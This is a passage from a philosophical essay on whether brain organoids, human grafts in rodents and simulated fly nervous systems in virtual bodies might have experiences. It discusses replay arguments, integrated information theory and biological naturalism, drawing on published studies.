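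Researchers face a similar problem with animals, but they have more evidence than choices between two outcomes. An injured animal may guard a wound or choose food that contains a painkiller, and its nervous system resembles ours in the parts that make pain unpleasant for us. Researchers lack most of this evidence for a fragment that only moves a paddle.

### Which circuits a fragment contains

A welfare judgement should therefore depend more on the circuitry than on the feedback. A simulated patch of visual cortex that loses at Pong gives little reason to worry about pain, even if its developer describes the signal after a miss as punishment. A faithful copy of the regions that make pain unpleasant would warrant precautions much more, especially if it included enough surrounding brain to work normally. They should start as soon as the copy runs, because if Boyd is right, it might be able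 to feel pain without any input.

Valence involves many brain regions, and nobody has a complete list of the necessary ones, so leaving out the best-known regions lowers the risk of suffering but doesn't remove it. Adding a pathway that only carries pain signals, like Stanford's, raises the risk less than adding whatever makes those signals unpleasant.

Feedback still matters if it reaches such circuits. A game that repeatedly put a copied pain circuit into the state the original circuit was in when the animal was injured would be worse than leaving the copy at rest. Long training might also change a fragment so that it responds to failure in ways the original tissue did not.

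Developers could check for both by examining the fragment's activity rather than its score. They could compare its activity after a miss with recordings from animals in pain, and test whether a simulated opioid reduces that activity as a real one does in the animal. A match would not prove that the fragment feels anything, but it would be a better reason to change the feedback signal than the name a developer gave the signal.

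## Human organoids transplanted into rodent brains

Pașca offered the reassurance that the pain-pathway assembloid lacked the brain regions that make pain unpleasant. His group has also transplanted human cortical organoids into rats and mice, which have such regions, as well as bodies, senses and needs. Rodents can almost certainly suffer, so these experiments raise welfare questions even if the human tissue never has an experience of its own.

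### Cortical organoids in newborn rats

Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, injected organoids into the somatosensory cortex of rats that were three to seven days old, when nerve fibres from the thalamus and other cortical areas were still growing into that region. The rats had deficient immune systems, which kept them from rejecting the human cells.

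Two months later, scans showed a graft in 81% of the rats. The grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months. Rat blood vessels and microglia spread through them, both of which organoids in dishes usually lack. At about eight months, grafted neurons had six times the total branch length of neurons of the same age in a dish. The tissue still lacked inhibitory cells and clear layers.

To identify the human neurons in living rats, the team gave them a light-sensitive channel that makes them fire under blue light. When the researchers flicked the whiskers of three anaesthetised rats, 13 of about 24 identified neurons fired more. The response peaked about 650 milliseconds after the touch, while a rat's own cortex normally responds within a few tens of milliseconds. The touch may simply have set off one of the bursts in which the grafted neurons tended to fire together. If so, the graft's activity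 showed that something had touched the whiskers but carried little information about what it was.

In *Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice*, visual stimuli also produced activity in the organoids that matched activity in the surrounding mouse cortex. The review *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* adds that under anaesthesia, grafted neurons fired in bursts that lined up with the host's slow waves. This suggests that the animal's state of arousal affects the graft, whereas a surgically isolated hemisphere no longer receives that influence.

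### Light in the graft as a cue for water

Revah and colleagues next tested whether activity in a graft could influence a rat's behaviour. They placed an optical fibre in the grafts of 18 rats. In nine of the rats, the human neurons had the light-sensitive channel, and in the other nine they had only a fluorescent protein. Blue or red light came on for five seconds at a time in random order, and a rat received water if it licked while the light was blue.

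On the first day, the rats licked equally often under both colours of light. By day 15, eight of the nine rats with the channel had learned to lick more during blue light, and none of the controls had. The controls received the same light, so the successful rats were not just responding to the sight of it.

Revah and colleagues trained rats to use activity in the graft as a cue for water, and concluded that the grafts can drive reward-seeking behaviour. The result is good evidence that signals from the human cells reached the rest of the brain. But the learning could have taken place entirely in the rats' own neurons, and stimulating the rats' cortex with an electrode would probably have worked as a cue too.

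The experiment also doesn't show how the stimulation felt to the rats, if they felt it at all. In trained rats, it activated regions involved in motivation and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region involved in pain and defensive behaviour. Researchers could test whether rats dislike the stimulation by letting them move between two chambers and switching the light on in only one. If a rat kept leaving that chamber, this would be evidence about its welfare that the licking task could not provide.

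### Mice with a mostly human cortex

Human neurons develop so slowly that a rodent's own neurons take most of the available connections first. In September 2026 Pașca's group reported a way to avoid this. Cottier's *Human brain organoid transplants mesh with mouse brains, forming active neural circuits* describes how the team deleted a gene that mouse embryos need to form the cerebral cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. The researchers placed four organoids in the empty space in each mouse, and within a few months the number of neurons had grown from about 400,000 to about four million.

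Knoblich, Helmstaedter and Schäfer (2026), in *Mäuse mit Großhirn aus menschlichen Stammzellen*, report that the human tissue made up about 92% of the animals' cortical volume after three months. This is a share of the cortical tissue the mice had, so it is a poor measure of how much of a normal cortex the graft replaced. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that the deletion removed about 14 million mouse neurons, and the human cells made up for less than a third of them. The tissue was also immature. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened*, writes that even after six months it was comparable to human cortex around the middle of pregnancy, and it had no organised layers.

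Human nerve fibres extended through the mouse nervous system as far as the spinal cord, and mouse neurons formed connections with the graft. Outside experts disagreed about how much this proves. Jürgen Knoblich thought the study showed convincingly that the human cells had integrated completely. Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the anatomy was well documented but the function was not. Schäfer's judgement fits the evidence better, because the coordinated activity was recorded within the graft. The recordings show human neurons communicating with one another, but not how much they affected the mouse.

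Mice without a cortex still walked, mated, slept and woke, but they did badly on memory tasks. Mice with grafts had better coordination in a walking test, showed some working memory in a Y-shaped maze and interacted more with other mice. The team acknowledges that it did not establish whether the human neurons caused these improvements. The graft might instead have released growth factors that helped the remaining mouse neurons. Researchers could check by briefly silencing the human cells in a mouse that does well in the maze. If its performance dropped during the silencing and recovered afterward, the cells were probably contributing.

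One result suggests that the grafts affect movement. After a period of low oxygen, mice with grafts had trouble walking, while ordinary mice did not. However, dying human tissue could also have caused this by harming the mouse neurons around it.

Simon Hippenmeyer, a neuroscientist outside the team, called the work "absolutely transformative". Knoblich doubted that it would play a large role in research, because the human cells restored only a small part of the lost abilities. Muotri, who led the 2019 organoid study, objected that it is hard to separate the activity of the human neurons from that of the mouse neurons. The same difficulty applies to assessing welfare, since any sign of distress would come from the mouse as a whole.

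### The animal's needs and experience

A graft and its host grow their own connections in both directions, whereas engineers decided what each of DishBrain's pulses meant. The rat also seeks water because it needs it to live, and the graft dies if the rat does, whereas reaching the virtual "food" did not benefit the cultures on the CL1. But the graft does not have to do anything to get this benefit, because the rat would drink even without the graft.

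In the licking task, the light followed its schedule whatever the rat did, so the task did not form a closed loop through the graft. The graft got feedback in ordinary life, because whenever the rat moved, its whiskers touched something new, and that probably changed the graft's input. A graft placed in a newborn rat therefore has a body for most of its development, and Croxford and Bayne's case against disembodied organoids does not apply to it once it has connected to the rat's brain.

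The rat could already suffer before the operation, so the first question is how the graft changes its life. Revah and colleagues found no clear problems with movement or memory and no abnormal EEG, and 74% of the rats were alive a year later. Dong and colleagues, in *Human cerebral organoids establish subcortical projections in the mouse brain after transplantation*, trained mice to associate a sound with something frightening. Mice with grafts then showed a stronger fear response to the sound than mice without them. They may have felt more fear, or they may just have remembered the sound better. The review *Brain Organoid Transplantation* notes that Revah's rats showed no such increase, perhaps because their grafts were in a different part of the brain.

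The mice without a cortex seem better off with a graft than without one, but they still have a damaged brain and are more vulnerable to low oxygen than ordinary mice. According to some theories, consciousness requires a cortex. If so, these mice might feel nothing until a graft works well enough to replace it, and the human tissue would then give them the ability to suffer. If deeper brain structures are enough for consciousness, the mice can suffer even without a working graft. Since they sleep, mate and respond to other mice, it is safer to assume that they can.

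The team ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. Nita Farahany, a law professer who served on the project's external ethics board, told NPR that this was before the cells could form a connection that researchers regard as a hallmark of consciousness in human development. The limit addresses consciousness that depends on the graft, but it does not protect the mouse from suffering it could experience without the graft. If she meant the connection between thalamus and cortex, the limit is also stricter than earlier practice, because grafts in the 2022 rat experiments already received input from the thalamus.

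### Whether a part can be a subject

If a graft contributed to an experience, would that experience belong to the graft or to the rat? In Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious*, the philosopher Matthew Owen describes the view that only whole people and animals are conscious. On that view, a graft, like a transplanted kidney, is not a subject of experience, though it could become part of what the rat uses to feel.

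The opposing view identifies consciousness with certain neural mechanisms, so a graft that contained them could be a conscious subject in its own right. *Cerebral organoids conscious subjects or zombies* (Blog of the APA, 2020) replies that researchers have studied these mechanisms only in the brains of whole organisms. This is a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that consciousness requires a whole organism, since every brain in those studies was also on Earth and nobody considers that a requirement.

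Both views have awkward consequences. If only organisms are conscious, then a brain that doctors keep alive and active outside the body either counts as an organism or lost its consciousness when it left the skull, even if its neurons kept firing as before. The view that mechanisms are enough may imply too many subjects. One hemisphere can support consciousness after hemispherotomy, so each half of an intact brain may contain a sufficient mechanism, but hardly anyone thinks an ordinary person is two or three subjects.

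Integrated information theory avoids this by adding a rule. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* applies the rule to grafts and concludes that a well-integrated one would stop being a separate subject and become part of the combined brain's consciousness. Some invented values of Φ show how this works:

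| Connection | Rat's brain alone | Graft alone | Both together | Conscious systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 5 | 3 | Rat's brain and graft, separately |
| Stronger | 50 | 5 | 49 | Rat's brain and graft, separately |
| Slightly stronger still | 50 | 5 | 51 | The combined brain only |

The last two rows differ by a tiny change in the connection, which ends the graft's separate consciousness even though its neurons may fire almost exactly as before. That is hard to believe, but any theory that gives a definite number of subjects needs a boundary somewhere.

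For a well-connected graft, the organism view and this version of the mechanism view have nearly the same practical result, that the animal is the one subject to protect. They differ over organoids in dishes and over grafts that have a blood supply but few working connections. Schäfer's doubts about the 2026 grafts therefore matter, because on the mechanism view a poorly integrated graft could have experiences separate from the mouse's. Owen considers organoids in dishes far more ethical to use than animals, which are conscious subjects. On that view, transplantation makes tissue that had no welfare part of an animal that has welfare.

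### Joining a simulated fragment to another brain

Connecting a simulated patch of visual cortex to a game gives it new input without adding any brain regions. Connecting the same patch to a simulation of the rest of a mouse's brain could make it part of a system that sees, remembers and perhaps feels pain, if simulations can have experiences. The main welfare concern would then be for the larger simulation. A developer who removed a patch from a simulated brain and put it back would not have created a second subject of experience.

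A loose connection might leave two systems separate, just as two people remain two people when they talk. Developers could roughly gauge how closely a patch is integrated by switching it off and measuring how much activity changes elsewhere. They could also replay the patch and the rest of the brain in separate runs, giving each the other's recorded signals as input. This separation would end a single subject, perhaps leaving two, if a single subject requires a live connection, but it would make no difference if only the pattern of firing matters.

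Developers could also connect a fragment to a living animal through electrodes. Even a fragment with no experiences could hurt the animal by stimulating the wrong region. In Revah's licking task, a program that produced the same signals as the graft would probably have worked equally well as a cue and felt just as pleasant or unpleasant to the rat. Precautions should therefore start with the signals that reach the animal, without waiting to find out whether the fragment has experiences. The two-chamber test would also work here, with the fragment connected in only one chamber.

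## A simulated fly visual system run with and without a body

Researchers have already connected a simulated brain fragment, a model of part of a fruit fly's visual system, to a simulated animal. One team trained the model on film clips, and another used it to guide a virtual fly whose movements changed what reached its eyes. Both teams used the same network, so comparing the two cases is a good test of what a closed loop adds.

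### Learning to detect motion from a film

A connectome maps the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, but it doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) estimated these missing values by training a model on a task.

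The model covers 64 types of cell in the pathways that detect motion. The team combined several partial wiring maps into one repeating pattern and tiled it across 721 columns, one for each facet of the eye. This gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Many neurons in this part of the fly's brain do not fire spikes, so each model neuron has only a voltage *V*, which changes according to an equation of this form:

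$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + L_i + \sum_j s_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\max(0, V_j)$$

- τ sets how slowly the neuron responds, and *V*<sup>rest</sup> is its voltage without any input.
- *L* is the light reaching the neuron, which is zero for all except the light-sensitive cells.
- *N* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i* on the map.
- *s* is +1 if those synapses excite and −1 if they inhibit.
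- α is the strength of a single synapse.

Neurons of one type share the same τ and *V*<sup>rest</sup>, and all connections from one type to another share the same α, which leaves only 734 unknown numbers.

To find them, the team showed the model clips from the animated film *Sintel* and trained it to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small second network converted the neurons' voltages into the estimate. It received voltages from only one instant at a time, so the fly model had to compare the present image with earlier ones to detect motion. Software repeatedly adjusted the unknown numbers to reduce the error. Because the clips were fixed, the visual network learned entirely in an open loop.

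Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of a simulated fly visual system and compared them with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Together, the versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or darkening. They also identified the fly's known motion detectors, although the training used no recordings of neural activity.

However, the wiring and the task did not fully determine what the neurons did. One type of motion detector preferred upward motion in some versions of the model, as it does in the fly, but downward motion in others and no direction at all in a third group. The three groups performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.30, 5.32 and 5.36. A developer who judged a copied circuit by its wiring and its score could therefore be wrong about what its neurons do. This matters for any welfare judgement that depends on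 which circuits a fragment contains.

### The same network in a walking body

Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroMechFly v2*, put the trained network into a simulated fly with jointed legs, compound eyes and a physics engine to calculate its movements. The fly had to follow a second fly that walked in a preset circle. The loop worked like this:

1. A virtual camera for each eye produced an image, which software reduced to 721 brightness values. This happened 500 times per simulated second.
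2. The values for each eye drove a separate copy of the best-performing visual network.
3. Software read the voltages of 34 cell types that carry signals out of the visual system. For each facet, it averaged how far these voltages were from their usual values in an empty arena, in standard deviations. If the average exceeded 7, the software treated that facet as pointing at the other fly.
4. A formula converted the other fly's position into a command for the legs on each side.
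5. A walking controller moved the legs, and the body's new position changed the next image.

The formula for the leg command was:

$$D = 1 - 3a, \quad \text{kept between } 0.4 \text{ and } 1.2$$

Here *a* is the other fly's position in the view of the eye on that side, from 0 at the front edge to 1 at the back. If the other fly was a tenth of the way back in the right eye's view, the right legs received a command of 0.7. If it was a fifth of the way back or further, they received the minimum of 0.4. Weaker steps on the right made the body turn right, towards the other fly.

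The follower succeeded in all 11 trials on flat ground. On uneven blocks, it succeeded in most trials if its neck kept its head level and failed in most otherwise. The neck movements came from another small network, which the team had trained to predict the body's tilt from the leg joints and the feet's contact with the ground. A second loop, outside the visual network, therefore kept the images steady.

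Wang-Chen and colleagues changed the visual network's code to process one image at a time instead of a whole set of clips, but they kept the trained values. No connection changed strength while the fly walked, and the network received no signal for success or failure. The goal was in the formula for turning. Reversing the formula would have made the fly turn away from the other fly without any change to the network's wiring.

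Anyone who thinks the network began to warrant welfare concern when it got a body must therefore attribute the change to the new sequence of images or to the loop itself.

### Whole nervous systems in simulated bodies

Lifelike movement can come from parts of a model that copy no nervous system. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025), the fly body can walk and fly under controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead builds the fly's wiring into the controller, but the controller still needs training. Another group connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly, so with enough training the wiring doesn't have to come from a fly.

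The worm model BAAIWorm includes the motor neurons that drive its muscles. A virtual fly that the company Eon Systems demonstrated in March 2026 has about 140,000 brain neurons but no copied nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It found food by taste, groomed itself and ate. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a few hand-picked brain neurons controlled ready-made walking and grooming programs. The fly also contained Lappalainen and colleagues' visual network, but the network's activity was "decorative", because it had little influence on the body's behavior.

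In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord and placed the untrained network in the NeuroMechFly body. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas, compared with 18% when the team shuffled which neurons connected to which.

A hand-written rule decided which way the fly turned by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network supplied the rule with a number for how attractive the odour was. In one arena, flies without a mushroom body, a brain region important for learning about smells, never reached an odour source. When the team fixed the number near its normal value, the same flies reached every source. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the loop and also traced the navigation to the rule. In Muñoz Arias's own simulations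 of two fly connectomes, the wiring extended the mouthparts towards sugar and resisted a push on a leg, but could not coordinate six legs or hold the body up.

Unlike the visual network, Minnick and colleagues' fly could learn. In one experiment, a simulated dopamine signal reduced the average strength of 8,377 connections in the mushroom body by almost three quarters while the fly was near an odour. All 20 flies reached the odour before this training, and none did afterwards. Running in a loop had changed the network lastingly, so it might seem that a recording could not reproduce everything the loop had done.

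### The replay argument

It can, as long as the simulation is deterministic, meaning that its present state and input completely determine its next state. Let *x* stand for everything the software stores about the network at one step, including every voltage and every connection strength. Let *u* be the input at that step. The program then applies a fixed rule *F*:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t)$$

The argument has five steps:

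1. Run the network in a closed loop from a starting state *x*₀ and record every input.
2. Restore *x*₀ and start a replay run with the recorded inputs.
3. The first state is the same in both runs. Whenever the states and inputs match at one step, *F* produces the same state at the next, so all the later states match too.
4. Connection strengths are part of *x*, so the replay run also repeats everything the network learned, at the same moments.
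5. If internal states alone determine experience, the two runs contain the same experience or both contain none.

So either experience depends on more than a system's internal states, or closing the loop does not itself create it.

A network of two units is enough to check this by hand. Unit A is a sensor and unit B moves a body towards an object:

- The eye sends an input of 1 if the object is more than one pace away, and 0 otherwise.
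- A takes the value that the input had one step earlier.
- B adds *w* times A's previous value to its charge. If the charge reaches 1, B fires, its charge returns to 0, and *w* grows by 0.5.
- Each time B fires, the body moves one pace towards the object.

The connection strength *w* starts at 0.5, and the object is two paces away. In the replay run, B is disconnected from the body, which stays where it is.

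| Step | Distance, closed loop | Distance, replay | Input | A | B's charge | B fires | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 1.5 |

The last five columns are the same for both runs. B first fires after two inputs from A, then fires again after only one, because the connection has strengthened. This learning happens in the replay run too, although the body never moves. Only the distance columns differ, and they describe the world, not the network.

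Developers could do the same with the follower fly. Ten seconds of walking would require about 7.2 million recorded brightness values for the two eyes. The computer must reuse any random numbers. It must also add numbers in the same order each time, because tiny rounding differences can grow in a large network.

The argument does not assume that a simulation can have experiences. It also leaves open whether a past loop matters, because both runs start with the same wiring, whatever its origin.

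### What the loop still changes

A closed loop affects which states a network reaches. Suppose the two-unit network receives a film in which the object always looks far away, so the input is 1 at every step. Its first three states are the same as before, but A is still active at step 3, so B fires again at step 4 and *w* rises to 2.0 instead of staying at 1.5. Without feedback from its own movement, the network keeps responding and its connection keeps growing.

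The loop matters even more for behaviour. Minnick and colleagues recorded the commands that their fly's network sent to its legs, then played them back to a body that started facing 30 degrees away from its original direction, with the network's new output having no effect. The body reached 2% of the odour sources, compared with 94% for flies that started in the same rotated position with a working loop. The old commands should have worked perfectly if the body had started exactly where it did the first time.

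This experiment played recorded outputs to a body, which is nearly the reverse of a replay run, where recorded inputs are played to a network. It is good evidence that navigation needs feedback, but it provides no evidence about whether experience does, because the recorded commands would have moved the body the same way with no network running.

A closed loop could still matter a great deal for welfare because it affects which states occur. A loop that drove a copied pain circuit into its injury state might also let the fragment escape that state, which a fixed series of inputs would not. But replaying a recording can reproduce any series of states that occurred in a loop. If those states could make the closed-loop run contain suffering, running it again with the outputs disconnected would be no safer.

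### Alternatives that never happen

One reply is that two systems can go through the same states and still differ in what they would have done with different inputs. Many people who think the right computation is enough for consciousness also think this difference matters. A calculator multiplies 3 by 3, and a strip of paper printed with "3 × 3 = 9" doesn't, because only the calculator would also give the right answer for other numbers.

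Maudlin used this idea against the computational view in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). His imaginary machine, Olympia, goes through a fixed sequence of movements that matches what a real computer would do with one particular input. Spare machinery can be connected to take over if the input is different. Olympia performs the full computation only when this machinery is connected. But the spare machinery never moves, so it is hard to see how connecting it could make the difference between having an experience and having none.

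*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes a simulated "visual cortex" of five neurons. Green light made all five fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. The researchers recorded every neuron's voltage during green light. They then switched on a device that compared each neuron's voltage with its recording and injected current whenever the two differed.

When they showed the network green light again, the voltages already matched, so the device injected no current. The neurons affected one another just as before. Yet the network could no longer respond differently to red light, because the device would have corrected the voltages. The researchers call this a "counterfactual eraser". If computation produces experience, the device changes or removes the experience without affecting the neurons. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that it does produce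 experience.

Someone could instead accept the strange result. Integrated information theory also implies that the device matters, because Φ depends on the changes of state a system could undergo, including those that never happen. Defenders of the computational view have tried to avoid the result in other ways. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia does not really compute because its input is not an active cause of what it does. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that alternatives count only if they belong to active parts of the system, which would exclude Olympia's idle machinery.

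But a replay run is much less drastic than Olympia or the eraser, because it supplies recorded inputs and leaves the neurons free to respond to them. If someone changed the input at step 2 of the two-unit network from 0 to 1, B would fire at step 4, just as it would in the closed loop. The recorded inputs are also active causes of what the neurons do, so the replay run meets the condition that Olympia fails. *Does neural computation feel like something?* draws the same distinction using a subject whose glasses turn everything green. The glasses limit which inputs reach the brain but do not change how it would process others.

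A replay run loses only alternatives that pass through the outside world. If B had failed to fire at step 2, the object would have stayed two paces away in the closed loop and the next input would have been 1, whereas in the replay run it would still have been 0. Anyone who argues that the loop matters must therefore say that experience depends on how the surroundings would have responded to something the network never did.

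That is hard to believe. Suppose a child is playing a racing game with an unplugged controller, and a recorded race happens to match every turn the child makes. The child would discover the trick by steering differently, but until then the race would presumably look and feel the same as a real game. The example isn't conclusive, because the child still has a living body and can feel the controller. But it suggests that a world's inability to respond to different actions does not affect experience as long as those actions are never taken.

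### Experience as interaction

Enactivists can accept the other half of the argument's conclusion because the simulation interacts with the world in only one of the two runs. The runs can still differ in a way that matters to enactivists, just as two people can make the same movements with a tennis racket when only one of them has an opponent and is playing a match.

This reply is consistent, but it becomes less attractive after a small change to the replay run. Suppose the follower fly's body stays connected and starts in its original position. The network moves the legs as it did the first time, so the cameras produce the same images. The software then has two identical copies of each image, one from the cameras and one from the recording, and a switch determines which copy reaches the network.

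Flipping the switch halfway through the run would not change any voltage, movement or image. If the network could report what it saw, its reports would also be the same. An enactivist who thinks the loop creates experience must say that the fly's experience ends, or at least changes, when the software starts reading from the recording.

They could answer that only the camera image results from the turn the fly has just made. That is true, but the recorded image resulted from the same turn in the earlier run. The practical difference is that the camera image would have changed if the fly had turned another way. So the appeal to interaction here relies heavily on alternatives that never happen, and it has the difficulties that come with relying on them.

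The replay argument therefore makes it unlikely that closing the loop is enough to create experience in a deterministic simulation. It does not refute enactivism, because an enactivist might hold that experience requires a living body. On that view, the simulated fly had no experience even when its visual network was connected to NeuroMechFly.

### Why living tissue cannot be replayed exactly

Researchers could not run the same test on a neuron culture. Its cells release transmitter partly at random, and their ion channels open and close at random, so identical pulses do not produce identical firing. Researchers also cannot return the culture to its starting state, because its connections and chemistry change during the first run. Equipment like the counterfactual eraser could in principle force each neuron's voltage to follow a recording, but it could not reproduce the random molecular events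 inside the cells.

Because of these differences, replaying inputs to tissue can change what happens inside it. Suppose experimenters replay the pulses from a DishBrain game to the same culture, and random variation makes the neurons send the signal for up when they previously sent the signal for down. In a live game where the pulses depend on the paddle's position, the next pulses would reflect that movement, but the replayed pulses don't. The input then no longer fits the culture's activity, and learning rules that depend on timing could strengthen different connections.

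A similar mismatch occurred in the yoked rats' spinal cords. When tissue learns differently without control, this is probably because its internal states have changed, so the difference is not evidence that the loop itself adds to experience.

The replay argument is still relevant to tissue despite noise, because it concerns what would follow if the states did match. It might not be relevant if consciousness requires true randomness, since a replay that fixed every random event would remove that randomness.

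Developers can study the mismatch in a noisy simulation by replaying the inputs with new random numbers. The inputs would gradually stop fitting the network's activity, as they would with a culture. Comparing its connections with those from an exact replay would measure how much the mismatch alone changes what the network learns.

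## Whether findings about living tissue carry over to a simulation

The replay argument leaves open whether a simulation can have experiences. If it cannot, even alarming findings about an organoid would be no reason to worry about a simulation of the same tissue. Researchers who doubt that findings carry over have several reasons, which are easier to compare if we write the analogy out as an argument.

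### The argument from tissue to simulation

"Organisation" here means how the parts of a system affect one another, including how they would respond if someone disturbed them.

1. A piece of living neural tissue with a certain organisation might have experiences.
2. Whether it has them depends only on its organisation, not on its material.
3. An accurate simulation on an ordinary computer has the same organisation.
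4. Therefore, the simulation might have experiences too.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

| View | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only whole organisms are conscious | 1 | A piece of tissue is never a subject of experience |
| Biological naturalism | 2 | Consciousness requires a living system |
| Integrated information theory | 3 | The computer's physical organisation differs from the tissue's |
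| Computational functionalism | None, if the simulation is accurate enough | The right computation is sufficient for consciousness |

*Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor specifically biological. Agnostics withhold judgment on at least one of the premises. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that the biological and functional camps both overestimate what the evidence shows.

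If researchers could show that a culture has no experiences, that finding would carry over to a simulation more easily than the opposite finding. If functionalism is true, an accurate simulation of that culture has no experiences either. If biological naturalism or integrated information theory is true, the simulation has none whether or not the culture does. But if the culture does have experiences, only functionalists would expect the simulation to have them too.

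The argument also compares tissue with a simulation of that same tissue. A simulated patch of adult cortex copies wiring that no organoid has, so findings about organoids may not apply to it even if functionalism is true.

### Why the material might matter

In 2026 Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that silicon-based AI "is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it gets. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, quotes this conclusion and describes three arguments behind it: that intelligence is different from consciousness, that computation may not be enough for consciousness, and that some theories tie consciousness to a particular kind of physical system. The *Nature* article is about AI, but the doubts about computation apply equally to a simulated piece of brain.

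Seth presents a fuller version of the biological case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. One of its targets is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so if their experience faded along the way, they would still insist that everything felt normal. Many functionalists find this so implausible that they conclude silicon can support experience.

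Block replies that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If the material matters, experience would change during the operation, and the person might not notice. Seth adds that perfect silicon neurons are probably impossible. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties their firing to their metabolism.

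These are good objections to the thought experiment, where each device has to work among living cells. They are weaker against a simulation, which has no living neighbours and can represent chemicals as numbers. Dividing a cubic millimetre of tissue into cubes a thousandth of a millimetre wide gives a billion nitric oxide concentrations, which would fit in a laptop's memory. The difficulty is much more serious for a whole human brain, which is more than a million times larger. Seth's examples therefore show that a model with only voltages and spikes leaves things out, but they don't show that every simulation must.

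Seth's positive argument starts from the idea that brains constantly predict their sensory input. Predictions about the body help keep it alive, and Seth thinks they underlie emotion and mood. The drive to stay alive also extends into every cell, which continually rebuilds its own parts. So there may be no level at which the living material stops mattering and a program can be separated from it.

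In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth admits that this is a minority view and has no decisive argument behind it. One reason to take it seriously is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But until recently only living things had anything like a brain's organisation, so nobody could observe what that organisation does in something that isn't alive.

Seth worries more about consciousness emerging accidentally in organoids, whose cells are alive, than in new language models. However, his account ties emotion to regulating a body, which an organoid doesn't have, so the account gives much less reason to expect feelings in an organoid than in an animal.

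Seth also stresses that simulating something does not usually produce it, as when a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. But a simulated calculator does add, because addition is a computation. The rainstorm example therefore cannot settle whether consciousness is more like a rainstorm or more like addition.

### Integrated information theory and ordinary computers

Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, has a different reason for doubting conscious software. The theory is about how the physical parts of a system constrain one another, and a simulated neuron is not a physical part of a computer. A simplified measure of integration for two units, A and B, shows why this matters:

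$$\varphi = I(\text{both}) - I(A) - I(B)$$

*I*(both) is the number of bits of information that the pair's present state gives about its next state. *I*(*A*) and *I*(*B*) are the same quantity for each unit alone. Suppose each unit is either on or off, with all four combinations equally likely.

| Physical system | *I*(both) | *I*(*A*) | *I*(*B*) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons that copy each other's state at every step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
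| Two memory cells that each keep their own value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the pair of neurons, A's next state depends entirely on B, so separating the two loses all the information that determines it. A computer could store the simulated neurons' states in the two memory cells, but each cell's next state depends only on its own current state, so separating the cells loses no such information.

The processor does connect the cells when it updates them, so a full calculation of Φ would have to include it. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and Koch still expect a very low value because each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. That reason is incomplete, since each cortical neuron also receives input from only a tiny fraction of the others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) gives a better reason, which is that the computer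 would probably divide into many small parts, whatever software it ran. This remains a prediction, because nobody can calculate Φ exactly for anything as large as a computer or an organoid.

Integrated information theory can attribute a little consciousness to an organoid even when it receives no input, because its neurons excite one another in loops. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue that a computer could reproduce everything another system does without sharing its experience. Calculating Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, would not make a computer conscious either. The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) explains that the calculation is a tool for researchers and that the theory does not treat consciousness as an algorithm.

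On this theory, connecting a simulated fragment to a game would not make it conscious, because the same kind of hardware would still run it. Moving it to a chip whose physical units were wired together like the neurons might make it conscious, even if the pattern of firing stayed the same. The theory does not require a conscious system to be alive, whereas Seth's view does. The two theories cannot both be right, but the *Nature* article's conclusion about ordinary computers follows from either one.

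### The functionalist case

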